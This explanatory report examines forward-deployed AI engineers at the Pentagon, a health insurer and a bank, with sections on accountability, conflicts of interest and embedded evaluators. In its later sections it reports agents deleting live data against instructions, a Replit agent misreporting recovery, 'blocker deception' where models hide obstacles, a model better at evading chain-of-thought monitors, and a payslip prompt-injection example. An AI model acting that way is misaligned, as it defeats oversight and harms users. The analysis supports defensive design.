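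If OpenAI can stop anything, it will probably be through software. Goldman reported that before the deal, Altman had told staff the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do something the model refused to do. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the safety stack perhaps the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it could block a forbidden use as it happens. But the contract allows every lawful use, and Tillipman notes that it is unclear which term prevails if the safety stack blocks one. In January, defense secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

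Ending the contract is a poor substitute because the misuse has already happened by then. It also might not end the customer's access. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

The strongest version of OpenAI's case therefore relies on both the engineers and the software. An engineer at a military headquarters would notice a new kind of misuse and describe it to a safety researcher with a security clearance, who would update the classifiers to block it. This way, nobody would have to overrule a commander during an operation. The published terms allow for this arrangement but do not state that it exists.

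### How much a few engineers can see

In March, The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) objected that OpenAI had not explained how its experts could oversee a department with over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. A rough calculation suggests that whether they could do so depends on the kind of misuse.

If 20 engineers each read 100 requests a day, chosen at random from a million, they would see 0.2% of the requests. If a misuse involves *k* requests, the chance that they see at least one is 1 − 0.998*ᵏ*. That is 0.2% for a single request, 18% for 100 requests, and 86% for 1,000. A small team could probably come across mass surveillance, which takes many requests, but would almost certainly miss one unlawful request about a target. Classifiers that pick out suspicious requests would greatly improve these odds.

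The calculation assumes that the engineers recognise misuse. A request to match two lists of phone locations may be lawful or unlawful depending on the source of the lists. An engineer who helped build the project may know where they came from, and a remote reviewer probably won't, which favours embedding. But Tillipman argues that under the published terms, the government interprets what the law allows. If its lawyers approve of buying Americans' location data, an engineer who objects may have no breach to report.

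Even some critics accept part of OpenAI's argument. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* says the engineers arguably give the company more visibility into the Department's use. It doubts that this would be enough, partly because researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported bypassing the safeguards of every system they tested. An engineer on site might hear that users were bypassing safeguards. Transformer's larger doubt is whether OpenAI would refuse if the Pentagon told it to remove a safeguard, which adding engineers would not resolve.

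An engineer who speaks up may also be removed. A former Pentagon official asked The Intercept whether even a one-star general could raise a serious problem without Hegseth moving them to another post. A contractor's engineer has less protection than a general, and the Department could presumably ask OpenAI to replace the engineer.

### Evidence since the agreement

More of the contract became public in September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amended contract document dated 27 February. Under it, OpenAI embeds engineers to help government employees install and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands (the headquarters that direct military operations). They can therefore work close to the most dangerous uses,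 but that clause describes them as helpers.

The document also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. It might give the engineers real powers or have nothing to do with them. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' equivalent contracts for classified networks, so the comparison shows little.

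Another released document complicates the claim that reports from the field make later models safer. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the document called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected this wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

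Even if OpenAI is right about the draft, the request shows what a customer may want from embedded engineers. When a model refuses to summarise a report on a bombing, the engineer may help researchers correct a silly mistake. But the engineer could also help them remove a refusal that was there for good reason. In both cases, the researchers would hear about the change as an improvement the customer had asked for.

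Anthropic's engineers had worked with the Department for longer, so their experience is the nearest thing to a track record. According to Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources, they could monitor queries on classified work, although he did not know whether the contract guaranteed this. But Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) describes a court filing in which Anthropic said it had no visibility into Claude, and no technical means of controlling it or shutting it down, once the Pentagon had deployed it. S&P Global reported that at a separate hearing, the government did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude on government systems.

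Both accounts could be true, though neither describes engineers who could have stopped anything. The engineers may have seen queries on the Department's premises, with its consent, while the company had no access of its own. Anthropic also had reason to stress how little control it had, because the government was arguing that the company might sabotage military systems.

The company may not have learned much from seeing queries either. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Perhaps no engineer knew, or perhaps one did but was not allowed to tell him, since people with security clearances normally may not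 share secrets with colleagues who lack permission to hear them. An engineer bound by that rule can still warn the Department, but cannot tell the company's leaders whether the customer is respecting their limits.

OpenAI's arrangement may work better because OpenAI runs the safety stack itself and has promised security-cleared safety researchers the engineers could talk to. Neither OpenAI nor the Department appears to have published a case in which an embedded engineer caught or missed a misuse. Almost all the public evidence concerns the arrangement's design rather than its results.

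The military's use of AI has grown. In May, the Department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, for its classified networks, according to the German broadcaster DW. At the end of August, it approved ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). OpenAI's promise about engineers applies only to the classified work.

### An ordinary engagement in healthcare

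Few customers have the Pentagon's power or secrecy, so an engineer's position is usually simpler. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* job advert describes work for hospitals and insurers. The engineer builds the system and its safeguards for patients' data, and defines the tests, when a person reviews the output, the "escalation paths" (who must deal with a problem, and when), and the criteria for launch. After launch, the engineer uses errors and monitoring data to improve the system, and eventually hands it over.

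| Role | Department of War | Healthcare customer |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser** | Yes. Engineers help government staff install and use the models | Yes. The engineer leads the technical design |
| **Observer** | Executives say so, but OpenAI has not published the engineers' access or reporting lines | Yes, until handover |
| **Authority to stop** | None stated. OpenAI can block requests through its software or end the contract | None stated. The engineer sets launch criteria, but OpenAI does not say who decides if the system misses them |

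The healthcare engineer has far more influence on safety before launch. At the insurer, for instance, the criteria could require that doctors find no more than one wrongful refusal in a sample of 500 recommendations. If they found six, the engineer could point to a written standard, which is harder to dismiss than a general worry.

The engineer's lack of authority to stop the system also matters less here, because an insurer can switch off its own system and must answer to patients and regulators if it doesn't. The engineer mostly needs to make sure that somebody at the insurer would notice a problem and know how to respond. It is less certain that the engineer would press for a delay, since OpenAI measures success in this job partly by whether customers put the system into production.

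### Safety frameworks and reports from the field

A developer could make embedding safer by requiring every system its engineers build to pass a safety review. The main safety frameworks focus instead on severe or catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangers from a model's abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar focus. A system that an FDE builds benefits from any safeguards the developer adds to the underlying model under these frameworks. But an agent that wrongly refuses cancer treatment would not come near these frameworks' thresholds for catastrophe, however many patients it harmed.

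Usage policies, the developers' rules for their customers, address this kind of risk more directly. Anthropic's policy sets extra requirements for sensitive fields such as healthcare and law, including review by a qualified professional. However, when Anthropic revised the policy in 2025, it said that those requirements apply to systems whose output goes to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. Under that wording, a tool that only the insurer's employees see might be exempt, even though it affects patients.

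It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic requires anything more of the services firms. OpenAI controls the Deployment Company and could order it to review every system. Anthropic has only a minority stake in Ode, so it would probably need to write that requirement into its contract with the firm.

It is also unclear whether any of these firms publishes the incidents its embedded staff find. The cases OpenAI's Colin Jarvis has described, such as the weak voice model and the faulty code conversions, concern poor performance rather than harm. In those cases, engineers' reports reached researchers and led to better models. Engineers could report safety problems in the same way, but how often they do is unknown.

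A developer could find out how much its engineers add by having them and its remote monitors separately record incidents at the same customers. Suppose the engineers find 30 incidents, the monitors find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 40, half of which the monitors missed. The overlap can also be used to estimate the total. The engineers found half of the monitors' 20 incidents. If they also found about half of all incidents, there were about 60, and both groups missed about 20. The true number is probably higher, because incidents that are easy to spot tend to appear on both lists.

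## The view that embedding blurs responsibility and weakens independent checks

When a supplier's engineers work inside a customer, the people who recommend, build and test the system are often colleagues, and sometimes the same person. An engineer who reports a fault may also have designed the part that failed. Critics can object that nobody may be answerable when a jointly built system does harm, that the supplier's advice about what the customer needs may be biased, and that people who build a system tend to overrate it. The research behind these objections mostly concerns governments, software, repair shops and auditors, so applying it to the new services firms takes some inference.

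### Who is answerable when many people contributed

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for a bad one. Blaming the person at the top often means blaming someone who knew nothing about it, while holding everybody responsible gives each individual little reason to behave better.

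Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Programmers usually work in companies where nobody makes all the decisions, and their code often depends on code from other companies. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote, quotes her as writing that the immediate causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". She meant that the people closest to an accident may not have made the decisions that led to it.

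Several companies usually contribute to an AI system. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), point out that each company may see little beyond its direct suppliers and customers, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. Each company in the chain can add its own, often without the others knowing, and prompts that are harmless separately may produce biased results together. Companies may also keep quiet about known risks to protect commercial secrets, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026).

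People in the chain may also assume that somebody else is checking. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023) and found that many thought ethical problems were for someone earlier or later in the chain to handle. Modular software encourages this because a programmer can do good work on one module without thinking about the whole system.

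Suppose the health insurer's agent, which recommends whether to pay for treatments, wrongly recommends refusing an operation. The developer trained a model that sometimes misreads faxed records. An FDE told the agent to treat an unreadable test result as missing. A manager set a quota that left employees 30 seconds per case, and an employee confirmed the refusal. Each can truthfully say the refusal would not have happened without someone else's decision.

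The employee will probably get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying manually in such conditions.

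Many people contribute to any large project, so the argument counts against embedding in particular only if embedding makes their contributions harder to separate. That is plausible. When a systems integrator delivers finished software under a contract, the customer knows who wrote it. But an FDE may write half of a program alongside the customer's staff, settle the rest in conversation, and leave a few months later.

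Supporters of embedding can answer that it shortens the chain. If OpenAI's own engineers build a system on OpenAI's model, the developer has no integrator to blame. An engineer who talks to both the researchers and the claims staff can also see beyond the usual accountability horizon. But that engineer may know about both the misread faxes and the quota without having a duty to warn anyone about the combination. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, partly because, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out, researchers have documented few of the relationships between companies in these chains.

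Thompson still considered officials responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, by acting or failing to act, and did not do so in ignorance or under compulsion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is separate from deciding who must legally pay compensation.

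Both tests depend on records. Responsibility would be much easier to assign if the insurer's project log showed who chose the rule for unreadable results, who approved it and what they knew about the faxes. The many-hands argument therefore gives good grounds for making embedded teams record their decisions, though only weak grounds for keeping them out.

### When the seller also makes the diagnosis

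A car owner whose mechanic recommends a new gearbox cannot easily tell whether the old one would have lasted, even if the car runs well with the new one. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni called qualities that the buyer has to take on trust in this way "credence qualities". Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit that trust: selling more than the customer needs, selling too little to solve the problem, and charging for work the expert did not do.

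Experts do oversell in practice. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment.

An AI project resembles the gearbox example if the supplier knows much more than the customer about what would solve the problem, earns more from some solutions than from others, and can expect the customer never to learn whether something cheaper would have worked. The diagnostic that opens an OpenAI engagement seems to fit. The engineers look for where AI could create the most value, which they can do without asking whether a given problem needs AI at all.

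Suppose a distributor loses orders because two of its databases disagree. The supplier would earn a profit of $10,000 from cleaning up the databases. Building an agent that reconciles the orders every day would earn it $100,000, plus perhaps $50,000 a month from model use, for a total of $1.3 million over two years. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that an expert has no reason to recommend the wrong treatment if every treatment is equally profitable and the customer can see which one they received. To make the two options equally profitable here, the distributor would have to pay enough for the clean-up to give the supplier a $1.3 million profit, which it would not do.

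OpenAI's measures of success do little to correct this bias. The engineer who runs the diagnostic also builds the system, and OpenAI's London job advert lists production adoption as a sign of success. An engineer who told the distributor to clean up its databases and buy no agent would do badly on that measure. The advert also lists the effect on the workflow, which is a better measure for the customer, but somebody still has to compare that effect with what a cheaper solution would have achieved. A job advert doesn't determine bonuses, though, and managers may well praise an engineer who turns down a bad project.

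The best objection to the comparison with car owners is that large companies employ their own technical staff, test the system before they rely on it, and can take their business elsewhere. Suppliers that want to keep them have a reason to be honest. For example, OpenAI told the telecoms company early on that its voice model fell short.

But testing whether the system works doesn't show whether the customer needed it. Reputation may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, described in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter found that letting sellers build a reputation made little difference, and that competition lowered prices without making the market more efficient. Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem helped a great deal. Ode's push to charge for results has a similar logic, provided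 that the customer controls how to measure them. Ode could still choose an expensive solution where a cheap one would do, but the customer would at least not pay for a useless one.

A second opinion is the obvious remedy. Suppose a project will cost the customer $1.5 million, including its staff's time, and an independent review costs $60,000. If the review stops half of the worthless projects and none of the good ones, reviewing every proposed project saves money when more than 8% of them are worthless. Nobody seems to have measured that share among projects proposed by AI suppliers. The reviewer needs to be independent of the suppliers, which rules out the consultancies that hold stakes in the Deployment Company.

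### Why builders make poor judges

Even a supplier with nothing to gain may misjudge its own system. Engineers tend to test for problems they thought of while building, so a misunderstanding in the design often ends up in the tests too. If an FDE misreads one of the insurer's billing codes, both the agent and the tests' expected answers may contain the same mistake.

Pressure to deliver can make this worse. In the London advert, OpenAI makes engineers responsible for trade-offs between scope, speed and quality, and looks for people who "spot risks early and adjust without slowing down". The same engineer may therefore have to decide whether a system is good enough and miss a deadline if it isn't.

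The best-known example of this conflict comes from auditing. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly reviewing its own work. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by $586 million, and it filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

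Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars a firm that audits a listed company from keeping that company's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit or acting as its management. The auditor can still do some other work, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves it beforehand.

Researchers disagree about how much consulting fees distort audits. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign that the accounts had been adjusted. In the same year, Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link between these fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. Enron was an extreme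 case, and the risk Congress acted on is hard to measure.

Some of the AI developers' partners have to follow section 201 themselves. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest audit firms, all install AI systems. If PwC audits a listed bank, it generally may not also build an AI system that produces the figures in the bank's accounts.

Unlike auditors, though, FDEs do not certify anything. Investors rely on an auditor's opinion because they cannot check a company's accounts themselves. An FDE's test results normally go to the customer, which can rerun the tests or add its own. The law also lets makers of accounting software test their own products freely. Enron's collapse is therefore not a reason to stop FDEs from testing what they build, but it is a better reason not to treat their tests as proof for people outside the project, such as a regulator or the insurer's patients.

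Builders can fairly object that nobody else knows the system as well. An outsider might need weeks to learn what the FDE already knows, and could still miss a subtle fault. But OpenAI accepts the case for outside assessment of its own models, saying in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments help to "protect against blind spots".

An outsider can also check the system without knowing how it works. The insurer's nurses could judge 300 randomly chosen cases that the FDE had never seen. If they found no serious errors, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, assuming the nurses can recognise a serious error.

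### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders check some of its work from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the evaluators come from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. These "embedded assessors" have roughly the opposite job to an FDE's, because they work inside a company to judge it.

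GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, set out the reasons for such a programme. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models from a distance before release, but many risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. GovAI recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Also in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

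OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes, conversations with employees, and publication. Two of the evaluators have described their terms in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. Transluce will also tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused.

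Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that it refused.

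These protections are real, but the evaluators still depend on OpenAI for access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo had complained that the pilot covered only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

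The four also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. This makes it more like an FDE than an auditor.

Evaluators may also hope for future work. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from an association of AI evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that a harsh report will lose them their next invitation. An FDE whose employer wants the contract renewed has a similar worry, and usually has no comparable standard to follow.

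### Which of these rules could apply to services work

A rule requiring firms to disclose conflicts of interest would be the easiest to adopt. Before the diagnostic, a services firm could tell the customer whether its engineers hold shares in the developer, whether their pay depends on adoption, and what the firm earns if the customer uses the model more. A consultancy that recommends the Deployment Company could also disclose its stake. Customers would then know when to ask for a second opinion, though any bias would remain.

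Rules on pay suit reviewers better than the engineers who build systems. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work where payment depends on the outcome, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. The first rule makes obvious sense for someone reviewing Ode's work, but applying it to engineers would ban Ode's results-based fees, which may protect customers.

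The same goes for cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between an organisation and those who judge it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm cannot audit a company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule could keep a former FDE from reviewing the Deployment Company's systems for a year after leaving. But stopping an FDE from joining the customer would be a mistake, since the customer may need that person to keep the system running.

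Publication is harder. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. A services firm could reasonably ask for the same. A reviewer of the insurer's agent would also have to protect patients' records and the insurer's business secrets. The insurer's board could get the full report, as OpenAI's safety committee does. The public version could describe the types of failure, what the reviewer could not see, and whether the supplier asked for anything to be left out.

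A route for complaints would take little effort to set up. Transluce can take concerns to the superiors of the people it works with, and an FDE could have the same right, with a named contact on the customer's board and another in the developer's safety team. The engineer who noticed the insurer's quota could then report it to someone other than the manager who set it.

The customer should choose and pay the reviewer, so that the services firm cannot punish a harsh report by withholding future work. A full independent review would cost too much for a tool that drafts meeting notes. The expense is easier to justify for the insurer's agent, because it affects patients who had no say in how the engineers built it.

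## Who configures and watches a deployed system, and what happens when the engineers leave

An independent reviewer studies a system for a few days or weeks. After that, the system's safety depends on the settings that the engineers and the customer chose, and on whether anyone on the customer's staff still understands those settings a year later.

A mid-sized European bank receives 3,000 applications a month for personal loans of up to €30,000. A services firm owned by an AI developer builds the bank an agent that reads each application with its payslips and bank statements, orders a credit report, and works out whether the applicant can afford the repayments. The agent then recommends approving the loan, refusing it or asking the applicant for more documents, and it can email that request itself. A credit officer makes the lending decision. Officers used to spend 16 minutes on each application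 and now spend six checking the agent's work. EU law classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so regulators will also care about how the agent is configured.

### Nine layers of configuration

The table shows a likely division of the work. A bank with a strong technical team could make most of these choices itself.

| Layer | Who usually decides | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
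| **Model version** | The developer decides which versions exist and when to retire them; the FDE picks one | Everyone, but only the developer knows what changed in training |
| **Standing instructions** | The FDE drafts them; the credit department approves them | The bank and the services firm; the developer receives them with each request |
| **Data connections** | The bank's IT and data-protection staff, at the FDE's request | The bank and the services firm |
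| **Tools and credentials** | The FDE builds the tools; the bank's IT staff issue the credentials | The bank and the services firm; the developer receives descriptions of the tools |
| **Spending and action limits** | The FDE proposes them; an operations manager agrees | The bank and the services firm |
| **Human approval steps** | The bank's management; the FDE builds the screens | The bank; the developer usually cannot tell whether anyone checks the output |
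| **Logs and monitors** | The FDE builds them; the bank decides how long to keep the records | The bank, and the services firm while it has access |
| **Tests** | The FDE and the bank's credit specialists | Whoever holds the files |
| **Means of stopping it** | The bank, the services firm and the developer each have their own | Each party knows its own, and perhaps not the others' |

The bank can tie the agent to one dated version of the model or let it move to each new release. If the agent moves automatically, its recommendations may change before anyone at the bank has tested the new model. If it stays on an old version, the bank can miss improvements. In OpenAI's internal test of hard business situations, such as sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

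One sentence in the standing instructions can change who gets a loan. Suppose the FDE wants the agent to be careful about irregular income and tells it to use the applicant's lowest monthly income from the last three months. A freelance translator earned €1,000, €4,000 and €4,000 in those months. A repayment of €400 a month would take 13% of her average income but 40% of her lowest, so the agent recommends refusal. The same rule would hurt many other self-employed people, and the bank would discover this in testing only if its test cases included some of them.

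An agent can have access to too little data or too much. Without a record of an applicant's existing loan from the same bank, it may recommend another that they cannot afford. If it can read every transaction, its input will include payments to clinics, trade unions and churches, which should not affect the decision. Applicants' documents are also a risk, because somebody could hide an instruction to recommend approval in white text on a payslip's white background. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it can work because the model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's documents as the same kind of text.

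Credentials are the accounts or keys the agent uses to enter the bank's systems. An FDE in a hurry might give the agent an administrator's account for a demonstration and forget to replace it. An agent that only needs to fill in one field could then change interest rates or delete records. The bank is well placed to prevent this because the model only requests an action, and the customer's application executes it, according to OpenAI's guide for programmers. The bank's software can therefore refuse any request outside the agent's job, whatever led the model to make it.

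Limits on an agent's purchases matter most when nobody is watching it. If a fault made the agent order the same €1.50 credit report every ten seconds for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, it would order 21,600 reports and spend €32,400. A limit of three reports per application would stop it at €4.50.

Approval steps need enough people. Reviewing 3,000 applications a month at six minutes each takes 300 hours, which is about two full-time jobs. If the bank assigns only one officer, each application gets about three minutes, half the review time the bank planned.

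The bank also has to decide when the agent should wait for an answer. OpenAI designed Astra to wait on consequential decisions, but otherwise to proceed on sensible assumptions, where appropriate, if nobody answers its question. Somebody has to work out what "consequential" means for a loan. If an applicant's March payslip is missing, the agent might assume that it matches February's. That looks routine, but it determines the loan decision if the applicant lost their job in March.

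A useful log records the documents, the versions of the model and the instructions, the recommendation, the officer's decision and how long the officer took. If the bank keeps only the recommendation, it will struggle to explain a refusal six months later or find out whether a change in the instructions caused it.

The bank can collect test cases most easily from old loans, because it knows which borrowers repaid. But it never learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can learn little from these cases about how well the agent judges similar applicants. The bank's specialists would have to write test cases for such applicants and agree on the right answers.

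The bank can stop the agent by withdrawing its credentials, the services firm by switching off the software, and the developer by blocking access to the model. A bank with only an on/off switch may wait too long to turn the agent off, because each working day without it leaves about 140 applications for staff to process by hand. Intermediate settings would be better, such as one that stops the agent from emailing applicants but lets it keep preparing files.

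### The same model under different settings

OpenAI has published some evidence that settings like these change a model's behaviour. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had results close to GPT-6 Astra's, according to the summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). But in two of OpenAI's tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in the coding agent Codex substantially reduced these omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

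The loan agent could fail in the same way by recommending a refusal without mentioning that it could not open the applicant's bank statement. Instructing it to list every unreadable document would probably help. A more dependable safeguard would be ordinary software that counts the files the agent opened and holds back the recommendation if one is missing, because this does not rely on the agent's own report of what it opened.

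Checks outside the model also helped in OpenAI's test of business situations, where both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did better when OpenAI added further confirmation steps and automated review. OpenAI was testing its own products, but it had little to gain from publicising the omissions, so that finding is easier to believe.

Instructions cannot reliably protect data from an agent that has permission to delete it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his approval. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating test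 databases from live ones. This separation limits what the agent can reach even when it does not follow instructions.

Amazon had a comparable problem inside its own cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service customers use to examine their cloud costs. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame, saying that an engineer had broader access than intended and that any programming tool could have caused the same fault. If Amazon is right, the incident is an even clearer case of bad configuration. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

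Broad access can do harm even when the agent works properly. In August 2025 attackers stole credentials that connected Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to customer records in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft had exposed more than 700 organisations. The equivalent at the bank would be a stolen credential that opens every loan file since 2015. A thief could do much less with one that covers only open applications and expires after an hour.

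Three incidents are too few to show how common such incidents are, and companies have reasons not to disclose them. But in each case, narrower access would have prevented or limited the damage, and the customer or the engineers could have set that up without a better model.

Singapore's government gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can reach, deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, and checking that people still review the agent's work properly after they come to trust it. It is voluntary and was not written for European banks, but the bank could use it as a checklist when negotiating with the services firm.

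### What the developer can see from outside

The developer knows the model best but has a narrow view of the loan agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public interface for programmers. A tool call is a single action, such as looking up a record. The researchers could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same task. If the loan agent handles 3,000 applications a month and makes 25 requests for each, the developer receives 75,000 requests and cannot easily sort them by application.

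In Anthropic's data, about 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements from the text around each call, so it could miss a review that takes place later in the customer's own software. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can undo most changes, so the irreversible share may be higher in other work. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the loan agent does every day.

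Data-retention terms further limit what the developer can see. OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 let it keep requests from business software for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. With no retention, automatic classifiers can still scan each request as it passes, but nobody can read it later. A bank has good reasons to want such terms, because its requests contain customers' salaries and debts.

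Short retention periods make slow, cumulative harm hard to detect. Suppose the bank normally refuses 20% of applicants, but the agent causes it to refuse 30% of those from one district, where 60 people apply each month. In one month, the bank refuses 18 people there instead of 12. Chance alone would produce at least 18 refusals roughly one month in 25, so with dozens of similar districts, a few would reach that number every month. After six months, the bank has refused 108 people instead of 72, which chance would almost never explain. A developer that deletes its records after 30 days would never have six months of data to check, and it may not know which applications the bank refused even within those 30 days.

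OpenAI is also introducing broad monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which means a model acting against its users' or developer's intentions. Such a monitor might detect an agent working around a restriction. It would probably not flag the rule about the lowest month's income, because a model applying that rule is doing what it was told. The bank itself therefore has to watch for unfair or unwise lending.

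### How a system gets worse after the engineers leave

When the FDEs leave, the agent may work well and the bank's staff may understand it, but both can stop being true without anyone making an obvious mistake.

Eventually, the developer will retire the model, and the bank will have to test a new one. Suppose the bank has 400 test cases, and the old model got 24 wrong while the new one gets 20 wrong. The new model may have corrected 16 of the old errors and made 12 new ones. If most of the new errors concern self-employed applicants, the update has made the agent worse for them even though the overall score improved. Somebody at the bank has to compare the results case by case and know enough about lending to see the pattern.

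An update can also weaken the bank's monitors. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Mowshowitz notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring. A model can therefore behave better in alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* had already described this tension in the earlier model. The bank might see fewer alarms after an update and conclude that the agent had improved. To test whether the monitor still works, the bank could feed it some examples of bad behaviour.

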